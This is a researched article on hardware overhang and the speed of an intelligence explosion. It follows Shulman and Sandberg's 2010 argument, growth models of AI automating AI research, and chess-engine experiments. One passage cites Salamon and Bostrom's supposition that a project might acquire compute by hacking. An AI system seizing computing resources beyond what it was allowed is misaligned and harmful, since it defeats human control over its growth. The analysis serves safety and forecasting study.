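# The software-limited singularity: hardware overhang and the speed of an intelligence explosion

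## The 2010 paper and its argument

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good coined the phrase in 1965, and people who take the idea seriously still disagree about how fast an explosion would be. Its speed may depend partly on how much computing hardware already exists when someone finishes the first capable program.

In 2010 Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued that an intelligence explosion would be sudden if it came late and would start slowly if it came early, because the date affects how much spare hardware is available. If AI research mainly lacks ideas and programs, computers will keep getting cheaper while researchers look for the ideas. Human-level AI (AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, including AI research) will then arrive when there is far more hardware than it needs, and its makers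 can run a great many copies at once. If the programs are ready early and only the hardware is missing, the first AI will use nearly all the hardware its makers can afford, and they will have to wait for more before they can run further copies.

Shulman worked with the Singularity Institute, a Californian nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Sandberg was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and had already reviewed the field's mathematical models in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009). He noted that even slightly increasing returns (output that grows a little more than in proportion to input) tend to produce radical growth in these models. The two gave their talk in Munich on 6 October 2010, at the eighth European Conference on Computing and Philosophy. Their paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), is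 on pages 463 to 470 of the proceedings. The "singularity" in its title means an intelligence explosion. The same volume contains Sotala's *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening* (2010), which surveys the advantages an AI might have over human decision-makers, including hardware.

### The hardware argument

Shulman and Sandberg started from an argument that other people had made. They credit versions of it to the roboticist Hans Moravec, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff and the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, and set it out like this:

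1. Computer hardware will keep improving exponentially, so that within several decades processing power beyond that of the human brain will be cheap.
2. Once such power is cheap, people will probably write the software for human-level AI, and then for superhuman AI, within two decades.
3. So human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

The day after the talk, Sandberg published a summary, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), with different numbers and a different end point. Its premises are that processors on a par with the brain become cheap by about 2040, that human-level AI follows within 30 years, and that human-level AI leads to an intelligence explosion. It concludes that the explosion comes by 2070. Sandberg found the hardware premise "pretty plausible". He found the step from human-level AI to an explosion moderately plausible, because people can copy a skilled AI and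 run it fast, and because evolution did not shape humans to be good at AI research.

The hardware premise depends on an estimate of how much computation a brain does. Moravec, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), based such an estimate on the retina, which processes roughly ten images a second, each of about a million points. Robot vision programs take about 100 instructions to detect one edge or one movement, so a million detections ten times a second require 1,000 million instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of that figure, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and Moravec thought nobody would use one to imitate a single person. That would make economic sense once hardware that powerful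 cost about $1,000, which Moravec expected in the 2020s, extrapolating from a century of falling prices.

Moravec also had reason to think that better software would follow faster hardware. In computer vision, 1 MIPS had been enough to track a white line, and 100 MIPS enough to follow a road. Programs that read printed text became good when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, using hand-built detectors for the parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs appeared that learned the letters from examples. More computing power thus let programs learn some of what programmers had previously designed by hand.

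The other two sources fit the hardware argument less neatly. Solomonoff, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), expected the hardware for a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability to cost about $100,000 by 2005, but thought a general theory of problem solving might be discovered anywhere between 1986 and 2035. At the late end of that range, affordable hardware would have existed for thirty years before the theory did. Vinge, in *The coming technological singularity* (1993), thought that writing the software would probably be tricky, with many false starts, and that self-aware machines would therefore arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain. Shulman and Sandberg list Vinge as a proponent of the hardware argument, but he was already describing the situation that worried them. They contributed an analysis of what the surplus hardware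 would do.

### Why software might lag

Critics of the hardware argument usually dispute the premise that cheap hardware will soon lead to the software. Sandberg names Jaron Lanier, Douglas Hofstadter and David Chalmers, and gives the objection as being that people can have wonderful hardware without knowing how to make an AI run on it.

In his Munich talk, Sandberg said that the link between hardware and AI performance is real but weak in many domains. Faster machines had brought striking improvements in chess, text processing and computer vision. They had also let researchers evolve new algorithms and use bigger datasets, and the spread of computing had drawn more clever people into computer science. Still, better software often produced larger jumps than better hardware did. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold,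 but machine intelligence had not improved on anything like that scale.

It is hard to know how much the billionfold figure proves, because there is no unit of intelligence for measuring whether progress fell short of it. On Moravec's scale, a 100-MIPS robot, a respectable research machine in the late 1990s, has about the mental power of a housefly. If the threshold for AI is 100 million MIPS, someone who thinks hardware is the main constraint would have predicted decades of disappointing results below it. The record up to 2010 is therefore much stronger evidence against the idea that AI improves in step with hardware than against the idea that AI becomes feasible once hardware passes some high threshold.

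Sandberg attributes the slow progress to serial bottlenecks, steps that must happen one after another and that extra people cannot speed up. AI needs new algorithms, and the insights behind them are rare. Experiments take time to design and run, and researchers need the results of one before they can plan the next. Sandberg writes that ten thousand people researching for one year probably cannot beat a thousand people working on the same thing for ten years. Serial bottlenecks would explain why a twentyfold growth in the field produced so little progress. They also suggest that future progress will be slow and intermittent, possibly with little warning before the step that matters.

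### Two branches

Sandberg also assumes that an AI's effective intelligence is proportional to the fast hardware available to it, whether its makers use that hardware for speed, a larger mind or more copies. Greater effective intelligence means a bigger and faster explosion.

Someone who thinks hardware is the constraint would expect researchers to build human-level AI as soon as they can. The first one would therefore run near the limit of what a project can afford, on the future counterpart of Google's servers or of Sequoia, a supercomputer then being planned. Little computing power would be left for more copies, so the intelligence explosion would at first grow only as fast as hardware improves under Moore's law (the regular doubling of what a chip can do) or whatever replaces it.

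Someone who thinks software is the constraint should expect hardware to pass human level and keep improving, so that by the time the last software insight arrives, the available machines are far more powerful than necessary. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang", and it makes a rapid, sharp intelligence explosion possible. Optimists about software should therefore expect an early explosion that starts gradually, while pessimists should expect a late and abrupt one. Sandberg thought it hard to make a coherent case for an explosion that is both late and smooth.

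Suppose, using invented numbers, that affordable computing power doubles every two years and that in year zero the best-funded project can just afford to run one human-level AI. If the software is ready in year zero, the project can run one copy then, two after two years, 32 after ten, and 1,024 after twenty. If the software comes twenty years late, computing power has already doubled ten times, and the project can run 2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies on the first day. In general, a delay of D years with a doubling time of T years gives 2^(D/T) copies, so the surplus grows exponentially with the delay. A thirty-year delay would give 32,768 copies. A billionfold growth in affordable computing power between 1970 and 2010 implies a doubling about every sixteen months, and at that rate a twenty-year delay would give roughly the same number.

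The makers could also use the surplus hardware to run AIs faster. Salamon and Bostrom cited the paper in *The Intelligence Explosion* (2011) for the point that if software is the bottleneck, there may be enough hardware by the time the software exists to run AIs at speeds far beyond human thought. An AI running 1,024 times as fast as a person would do a year of human thinking in under nine hours.

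Twenty years is also the longest delay that the paper's version of the hardware argument allows. Somebody could therefore accept both premises, expect cheap hardware by 2040 and software by 2060, and end up on the sharp branch. The gentle branch requires the stronger claim that the software will be ready while a brain's worth of computing still takes a supercomputer. Moravec, the best-known proponent of the hardware argument, expected the opposite. If AI arrives only when a brain's worth of computing costs $1,000, a project with $20 million can buy enough for 20,000 brains at the outset. Sandberg pictured researchers spending as much on computing as their budgets allowed, while Moravec pictured them waiting for prices to fall. Sandberg's picture has proved more accurate, since AI companies now build some of the largest computers in existence, but it is an assumption about spending that doesn't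 follow from the hardware argument.

The 1,024 copies depend on a number of other things as well:

- Hardware must keep getting cheaper throughout the delay, which means that people must keep buying it for purposes other than human-level AI.
- The late program must need no more compute than the early one would have. If researchers find the software only by experimenting on ever larger machines, the program they end up with may need most of a large machine.
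- The project must be able to get hold of the hardware. Salamon and Bostrom imagine it buying compute until one more copy would earn less than its computation costs, or acquiring it by other means, such as hacking.
- The program must arrive more or less whole. Weaker versions that were already useful would have drawn in hardware, and done some of the research, before the first day.
- Making the AI must take no more compute than running it. Moravec already doubted this in 1998, and expected factory computers with perhaps 1,000 times the power of a robot's own processor to train the programs that robots would use. A project with such a computer could run about 1,000 copies on the first day with no delay at all.
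- Copies must be able to turn their numbers into progress.

This need for copies to be productive is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If serial bottlenecks explain why twenty times as many computer scientists did not produce AI much sooner, as they are supposed to, then 1,024 copies of a human-level researcher ought to run into the same bottlenecks, with most of them waiting for somebody else's result. Faster researchers would help more than additional ones because they would reach each insight sooner, but they could not shorten an experiment that takes a fixed time. Many AI experiments are themselves computations, which surplus hardware could speed up, though they would then compete with the copies for the same machines. So the argument establishes that a late AI would start with more resources. How abruptly those resources turn into ability depends on how well AI research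 can be done in parallel, and Shulman and Sandberg's own explanation of the delay suggests that much of it cannot be.

### What the authors thought should follow

Sandberg considered a sharp and unpredictable explosion dangerous. After a long run of disappointing results, most societies would be unprepared for one. There would be little time to make the AIs docile, and the advantage of moving first would tempt developers to compromise on safety.

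One response would be to prepare institutions for a surprise breakthrough. If AI seems to make little progress but occasionally advances significantly, that suggests software is the constraint. Sandberg suggested that it might then be important to have incentives that limit arms races and the spread of the technology, and researchers who recognise the risk. He also raised the possibility of deliberately slowing Moore's law, but asked who would want to do that. He doubted that institutions would prepare, because most groups would not see such a breakthrough coming, almost by definition, and few have reason to pay for extensive protection against something that looks unlikely.

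Another response is to shorten the wait for the software, since the hardware surplus grows with every year of delay. By this argument, faster progress on software now would mean a softer explosion, though that is a surprising recommendation from people worried about AI. The same logic later became a standard objection to pausing AI development. Sandberg presumed that shortening the wait would be very hard, because if removing the software bottleneck were easy, somebody would have done it.

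That leaves whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it as software. It seems to need less insight and more brute force, so it might arrive early and be limited by hardware. Sandberg thought work on scanning and neuroscience could speed it up immediately. Emulation might also teach researchers enough about cognition to set off AI development, which Sandberg considered relatively good news in this scenario because the resulting AI would also come early.

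Emulation can also stall for lack of insight. If the neuroscience turns out to be the hard part, hardware accumulates as before. In *Bad Emulation Advance*, Robin Hanson made a parallel argument about emulation alone. He thought progress in modelling brain cells was harder to predict than progress in the other parts, so a burst of insight there could bring a sudden transition and large inequalities of economic and military power. For that reason, he objected to a project by DARPA, the US military's research agency, that seemed to be advancing special computing hardware more than cell modelling.

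Sandberg thought emulations would be safer than AI, but this is not obvious. His co-author Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganism* (2010), described evolutionary pressures that favour groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups could help to solve global coordination problems, but they could also override human values. This is a serious reason to worry about emulation, which was the only one of Sandberg's options that somebody could start on immediately.

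### One term, several meanings

The term "overhang" became better known than the paper. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon used "computing overhang" for the same situation, in which the software proves very hard to develop and a lot of cheap computing power is available to run it once it exists. Nick Bostrom used "hardware overhang" in *Superintelligence* (2014) when discussing the speed of takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it.

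AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, gives the definition closest to the 2010 argument. In its *Hardware overhang* (2018), the term means that enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software for them. If people then turn that hardware over to AI, one powerful system soon becomes a large number of them. AI Impacts contrasts this with a case where the software arrives while the hardware is still expensive, so the first powerful AI is also expensive and stays rare. These are the same two scenarios as Shulman and Sandberg's, but AI Impacts does not date them.

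The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where much of this discussion took place, uses the term differently. In its entry *Computing Overhang*, the term covers any situation in which new algorithms use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. The entry's example is a production-planning benchmark that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, with hardware accounting for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. This kind of overhang does not require a long wait for software, because one good algorithm could create it even in a year when hardware did not improve.

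By early 2023 researchers were using several definitions of "compute overhang", and Zach Stein-Perlman, in *Taboo "compute overhang"*, recommended that people avoid the term or define it each time. When Stein-Perlman asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. Stein-Perlman thought this definition useless, because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, so the statement means nothing until someone specifies the methods. Stein-Perlman proposed measuring an overhang by how far developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. (Training is the one-off computation that produces a model, as distinct from the computation needed each time the model is used.) A commenter instead proposed splitting the term in two, with one part covering algorithms that reach human-level AI before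 developers have scaled training as far as they could, and the other covering the room that the first such AI has to improve its own algorithms.

A year later, in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024), devrandom returned to the AI Impacts definition as the one that matched the original use, and argued that the hardware used to train a human-level language model could run millions of copies of it at once. Whether there is an overhang can depend on the definition. If a company puts all the computing power it can obtain into one training run and produces a human-level model, there is no overhang by Stein-Perlman's definition, because the company has no more computing power to scale up with, but there is an enormous one by the AI Impacts definition, because the training hardware is now free to run the model.

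## Theory: whether surplus hardware makes the jump abrupt

The 2010 argument infers a sudden explosion directly from surplus hardware, because Sandberg assumed that effective intelligence rises in proportion to hardware. The inference fails if weaker programs are already using the surplus, or if a thousand times as many AI researchers make only slightly faster progress. However, training an AI creates its own hardware surplus, even when the software is developed early.

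### A slightly worse AI would come first

In an online discussion in August 2019, a commenter objected that any AI that owes its ability to spare hardware will follow a slightly less capable one, built slightly earlier with somewhat worse algorithms or less training data and run on the same spare hardware. That earlier AI will have had a predecessor too, so ability climbs as the algorithms improve, and the surplus never suddenly becomes useful.

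The reply was that the overhang argument concerns conceptual breakthroughs. An AI built before the breakthrough, even shortly before, cannot exploit the surplus hardware, and the arrival of an AI that can is itself the sudden jump.

The objection holds only if ability depends fairly smoothly on algorithms and data, all the way up to human level. The reply holds only if one insight adds a great deal by itself and programs without it gain little from extra hardware. Sandberg's view that insights are rare is not enough to support the reply. If human-level AI takes fifty rare insights and the first thirty already produce something useful, people will start using the surplus hardware after the thirtieth.

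So far AI has developed more as the objection assumes. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI company Anthropic, where AI wrote only a few per cent of approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. In March 2026 AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with people supervising only at a high level, and five months later it did 26%. A breakthrough could still make the jump abrupt, but it would have to be a large advance over systems that already do a quarter of this work.

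Progress through a chain of predecessors is continuous, but it can still be fast. Each AI that can do research makes the next one arrive sooner, and if progress is fast enough, two models released a few months apart could differ enormously without any discontinuity between them.

### Training leaves a surplus behind

The gradual scenario in the 2010 argument assumes that running the first human-level AI uses all of its developers' hardware. With current methods, training uses it all instead, and the hardware becomes available once training ends.

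Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives figures for a rough calculation of how many copies of an AI could run on the hardware that trained it. (Forethought is a research organisation, and Tom Davidson wrote or co-wrote all three of its papers discussed here.) The paper estimates that a human uses about 10²⁴ operations to learn over some thirty years. It assumes that training an AI able to automate AI research takes 10²⁸ operations, and that the trained AI matches a human expert when using the same amount of computation. Training therefore uses as much computation as 300,000 years of human thinking (10,000 × 30). If training lasts three months, the same hardware can then run 300,000 ÷ 0.25 = 1.2 million copies at human speed.

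In general, the number of copies is C ÷ (f × T), where C is the number of operations used in training, f is the number of operations per second that one copy needs, and T is the length of the training run in seconds. The formula does not include the delay between hardware and software, so a project whose software was ready as soon as it could afford the training would still start with 1.2 million copies, rather than the single copy implied by the 2010 argument. If hardware doubles every two years, delay alone would produce a surplus that large only if the software came forty years late.

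This greatly weakens the claim that an early intelligence explosion would start gradually for lack of hardware. Early and late explosions would both start with a large AI workforce, though a late one would have a larger workforce because the delay multiplies the hardware available after training.

Other estimates are of similar size. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the hardware used to train a frontier model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, rising to many millions within a few years. Chan and colleagues start from the hardware that already serves AI models. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (fragments of text) a day, and AI systems used about 5 × 10⁵ tokens on research tasks with an eight-hour limit. Dividing the first figure by the second gives twenty million researchers, with a tenfold uncertainty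 either way, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) also estimates tens of millions, but only for a narrow set of tasks. On AI Impacts' definition, then, much of the hardware for an overhang already exists, but the software is still missing.

These numbers assume that human-level AI will need about as much computing power to run as today's models, but the first version may need more. Forethought considers an AI that must think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand experts, roughly the size of the companies' current workforce. Such an AI would need less computing power as its software improved, so the surplus would arrive in stages.

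### The stock of researchers and the returns to research

Suppose the makers do get their million copies. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out a model that economists use for the growth of ideas:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of the software, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ falls below 1 when people working at the same time duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, labour equals the available compute C multiplied by the software's efficiency, so L = CA, and the equation becomes

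dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

An overhang raises C. This multiplies the speed of progress at every level of A but doesn't change the exponent of A, which determines whether progress accelerates. Each doubling of the software takes less time than the last if λ is greater than β, and more time if λ is smaller, however much hardware there is.

In this model, surplus hardware makes the same course of events happen faster. With λ = 0.6, the value Forethought uses, 1,024 times the hardware gives a speedup of 1,024^0.6 = 64 times, so five years of progress take about a month. This speedup is far smaller than Sandberg's proportional assumption implies, but it is still abrupt by ordinary standards, and it doesn't require progress to speed up further progress. A big enough stock of researchers could produce a sudden burst of progress that then fades.

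Whether it fades depends on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the equation above, r = λ/β. Forethought's first paper illustrates this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the next doubling takes only three papers, it takes 1.5 months, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. These intervals add up to eight months, at which point the model gives infinite progress. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice the effort of the last, which corresponds to r > 1.

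To estimate r, one can compare how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. Forethought took most of its figures from the research group Epoch AI:

- computer vision: 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4
- computer chess: 0.8
- data efficiency in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error): 1.6
- programs that solve logic problems: 3.5
- linear programming: 1.1

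Forethought raised its estimate to between 1 and 4 to account for improvements these measurements miss, such as better use of a model after its main training. It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers made all these gains with growing computing power, which an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware would not have.

The second paper, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, treats the stock of researchers separately from the returns. They suppose that AI replaces each human researcher with 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which is 900 times the labour. In a simple model, this makes progress about 15 times as fast. They also cite a separate survey in which five researchers gave answers that imply about 10 times. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32 for the initial speed-up, with a median of 8, and a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a median of 1.2. They assume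 that software can improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten before reaching its limits. They then run the model many times with values drawn from these ranges and hardware held constant. In about 60% of runs, at least three years of AI progress at recent rates fit into one year, and in about 20% at least ten years do.

The median of 1.2 is somewhat doubtful. Davidson and Houlden began with 1.4 from computer vision and doubled it because more efficient training also makes AI more capable. They then raised the result to 4 to account for later improvements to trained models. From there they lowered it to 3 for the lack of new hardware, to 1.7 for the lack of new scales to explore, and to 1.2 because they expected returns to worsen by 2030. Several of these adjustments are guesses, and most are large enough to move the estimate from one side of 1 to the other. The initial speed-up seems to merit more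 confidence, since it requires only that a large increase in research labour does some good.

Davidson and Houlden also tested the objection that weaker predecessors would make the jump more gradual. In one variant of their model, weaker AIs speed up research before full automation and use up some of the easy improvements. This hardly changed the finding. Three years of AI progress in a single year was still likely, but ten years of progress was still unlikely.

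Forethought's first paper also gives a reason to doubt Sandberg's claim that early explosions are softer. Software cannot improve forever on fixed hardware, so r must eventually fall to zero. The sooner AI automates research, the more room is left for improvement and the more likely r is to be above 1. An early explosion would therefore have less spare hardware but might accelerate for longer. This holds only if software would have kept improving during a delay in automation. If researchers are stuck on a missing insight during that time, the room for improvement is still there when they find it.

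Ord adds a limit that does not depend on r. Growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the time from one AI to its successor shrinks towards zero, and training runs can now take three months or more. Forethought answers that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. For example, a 30-fold gain could make a run three times shorter and the model ten times larger in training compute. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever approaching infinity at a finite date, so an explosion without such a date could still be fast.

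### When copies run out of experiments

AI researchers need computers for experiments as well as for thinking. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, therefore write the growth of algorithmic quality A as

dA/dt = θ A^φ F(K, L)^λ, with F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here θ is a constant, and φ shows whether better algorithms make further improvements easier or harder to find (it equals Ord's 1−β). K is the compute for experiments, L is human and AI research labour together, and λ is again the penalty for working in parallel. F is the resulting research effort, and γ is the weight of compute in it. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily thinking can replace experiments. Above 1 the two are substitutes. Below 1 they are complements, and a shortage of either holds back the whole. (At exactly 1 the formula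 for F becomes K^γ L^(1−γ).) With hardware fixed, an explosion requires

- φ + λ > 1, if σ > 1
- φ + (1−γ)λ > 1, if σ = 1
- φ > 1, if σ < 1.

When σ > 1, the condition for an explosion is r > 1. When σ < 1, the condition is much harder to meet, because meeting it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without any AI labour. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, so in their view whether an explosion happens depends almost entirely on σ.

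Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company buys far more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to salaries, the two are probably substitutes. This gave σ = 2.58. They then counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw compute, since those experiments get more expensive as models grow, and σ fell to −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

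The same data support opposite conclusions, and the data are poor. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. They concede that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also uncertain, because it fell to 0.89, below the threshold, when they calculated compute prices differently.

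Sceptics at Epoch AI had instead borrowed a figure from American manufacturing, where σ between labour and capital is about 0.7. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, works out what such figures imply. Davidson uses the same formula for F with equal weights, writes ρ for (σ−1)/σ, and treats the result as the pace of progress. If compute stays fixed while labour grows without limit, the pace cannot exceed 0.5^(1/ρ) times its starting value. For ρ = −0.2 that is 0.5⁻⁵ = 32, so an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. The formula also gives the effect of a finite surplus of researchers:

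| ρ | Speed-up from 1,024 times the labour | From about a million times | From unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 (manufacturing) | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10.5 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 110 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | 1,024 | no limit |

Davidson doubts that figures from the wider economy apply. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also describe the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Better algorithms also make experiments cheaper, so more can be run on fixed hardware. Some object that only experiments near the largest scale matter. Davidson replies that the world's capacity to run those has shrunk over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of compute, yet algorithms kept improving. That seems a strong reply.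 Davidson's other main reason is a judgement, informed by talking to AI researchers, that a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below 30 is doubtful, but a sceptic can simply disagree. Davidson settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0, which would let an explosion get well under way before compute held it back, and gives a 10–40% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on fixed hardware.

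The source of the surplus matters to the 2010 argument. After a training run, the machines can hold a million copies, but they can repeat an experiment of that size only once every three months, and only if the copies stop thinking. If experiments near the largest scale are the bottleneck, most of the copies will have to wait. But suppose the surplus built up during a long delay, and the late AI needs no more training than an early one would have. A project with 1,024 times the necessary hardware can then run 1,024 times as many full-scale experiments alongside its extra copies, and the ceiling in Davidson's formula rises by the same factor. Compute bottlenecks therefore restore some of the difference between early and late explosions that training requirements had removed.

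Even with more experiments, some work would still have to happen in sequence. Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report, listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, that progress with millions of virtual researchers may be capped by how well they can divide their work and recombine the results. Sandberg gave a similar explanation for why AI progress had been slow.

### Doubts about sustained growth

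In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad rejects the growth assumptions more broadly. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but thinks that sustained, accelerating growth far beyond it is an extraordinary claim without enough evidence. Good ideas get harder to find. Regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. A single bottleneck can also limit the whole process, since speeding up nine-tenths of an algorithm's steps can make it at most ten times faster. Energy, money and physics limit how far chips can improve. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and protein folding.

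Falling research productivity does not by itself rule out acceleration, because r already accounts for it. In Thorstad's own example, computer chips, research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Yet Forethought estimates that r for computing hardware is about 7 over the long run, but warns that this may be too high. Each improvement took more work, but the improvements were so large that progress would still have accelerated if the number of researchers had grown in step with them.

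The point about linear gains is harder to answer. The growth models assume that doubling software quality helps as much as doubling the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues themselves call a version of this assumption potentially questionable. If ability grows much more slowly than efficiency, r is lower than the estimates above.

The claim Thorstad criticizes is also stronger than the overhang argument, which requires only a large workforce at the outset, not decades of accelerating growth. The bottleneck objection applies to both.

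Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, conclude that an explosion through software alone is possible and that governments should urgently prepare for one. They report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research, but the uncertainty range for two of them extends below 1. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, if no other bottleneck appeared. They call the evidence on compute mixed.

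Their calculation uses λ = 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, an odd result in a model meant to allow for duplicated work. With Forethought's λ of 0.6 and the same r, the tenfold acceleration would take about three years instead of a year and a half. But the calculation starts from today's pace, leaving out any initial burst from the stock of copies. If that stock made progress eight times as fast from the first day, as in Forethought's median case, the original year and a half would shrink to about two months.

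AI does not yet contribute enough to research to sustain an acceleration. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress would keep accelerating without more people or compute if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared, and that this figure is rising.

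## Experiments: new software on old computers

The growth models rely on a guess about how much spare hardware a future program will have. People can measure this for programs that already exist. If a program from 2016 plays chess at the world champion's level on a computer from 1994, the hardware for that level of chess existed in 1994 and only the software was missing. The overhang is the time between 1994 and the year when comparable computers reached that level.

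### Chess

Chess suits this test because it has a long record and a consistent measure of strength, the Elo rating. Elo ratings are calculated from game results, and a player with a 100-point lead has an expected score of about 64%.

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke tested Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs. Hippke simulated old computers by limiting how many positions the program could examine, and had it play 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and against older programs. Hippke used old benchmarks to match each limit to a processor speed and a year. Stockfish 8 reached 2,850 points, the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov, at 68 MIPS. A 486 desktop chip from 1994 ran at about 70 MIPS. Three years later, IBM's Deep Blue needed 480 special-purpose chess chips to beat Kasparov. Hippke put the gap at slightly more than ten years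 at its widest, or two to three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in compute. It was narrower on the 386 machines of the 1980s, which were too slow for any program to play well.

Hippke repeated the experiment in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), calibrating it with the number of positions per second Stockfish 8 had been measured examining on old PCs instead of a general measure of processor speed. The estimated year of the hardware needed to reach Kasparov's level moved from 1994 to 1997. PC programs of the time did not reach that level until about 2006, so the gap was still roughly ten years. Hippke now thought the first version had implied a gap of about fifteen.

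The repeat assumes 22.5 seconds per move, the average when a player has 15 minutes for 40 moves. Stockfish 8 started at 3,302 points, searching 17.5 million positions per move, and Hippke halved its compute twelve times. It lost 14 points at the first halving and 335 at the last.

The 1997 date is rough. Hippke lists a 1995 Pentium at 6,200 positions per second, or about 140,000 in 22.5 seconds, and the program is rated nearly 2,980 when it searches that many positions per move. By these figures, a PC could have matched Kasparov before 1997. Championship games also allow closer to three minutes per move, which would make the date even earlier. Hippke concedes that the matching of speeds to years could be off by a factor of a few.

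A commenter pointed out another error. Hippke had called Stockfish 8 the strongest program of 2020, but it dates from 2016, so the experiment leaves out four years of software progress. Hippke had already noted that Stockfish 11 was about 150 points stronger on modern machines, but doubted that much more improvement was possible on very slow ones.

It is also unclear whether anyone could have written Stockfish 8 in the 1990s, even with the right ideas. Its developers test changes by playing thousands of fast games on modern computers. The experiment shows that a 1990s PC could have run the program, but developing it may have taken far more compute than anyone had then.

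### Old programs on new computers

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano offered prizes of up to $10,000 for testing new chess engines on old computers and old engines on new computers. Newer engines are better partly because programmers designed them for bigger machines. That adaptation doesn't help a new engine on an old computer, but an old engine on a new computer does worse without it. Comparing the two results shows how much of the progress is adaptation.

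Hippke ran the reverse experiment in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Rebel 6, from a line of programs that had been among the strongest of the 1990s, played 1,000 games against a modern Stockfish on a modern computer and lost them all. We can't tell much from this result about how much the faster machine helped, because the two programs' published ratings, with Rebel on a 1990s PC, were already 1,129 points apart. At that gap, Rebel could expect one draw in about 2,200 games.

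Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much compute to equal Stockfish 13, from 2021, but good desktop processors had become only eight times as fast in those years. The faster hardware closed between 30% and 50% of the rating gap, depending on the rating list, and Hippke attributed the rest to software. All of these games were very fast, at 30 seconds or less, and the split could differ in longer ones.

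Christiano concluded from Hippke's results that, with software from two decades later, a project could have won the 1995 world computer championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's compute. Hardware improved far more than 1,000-fold over those two decades, so by this measure it mattered more than software. But software looks much more important at modern strength, which the old programs can't reach with any practical amount of compute. The fiftyfold saving is the relevant measure of the surplus in 1995, because a project with the later software could have run about fifty champion-level programs on the winner's hardware.

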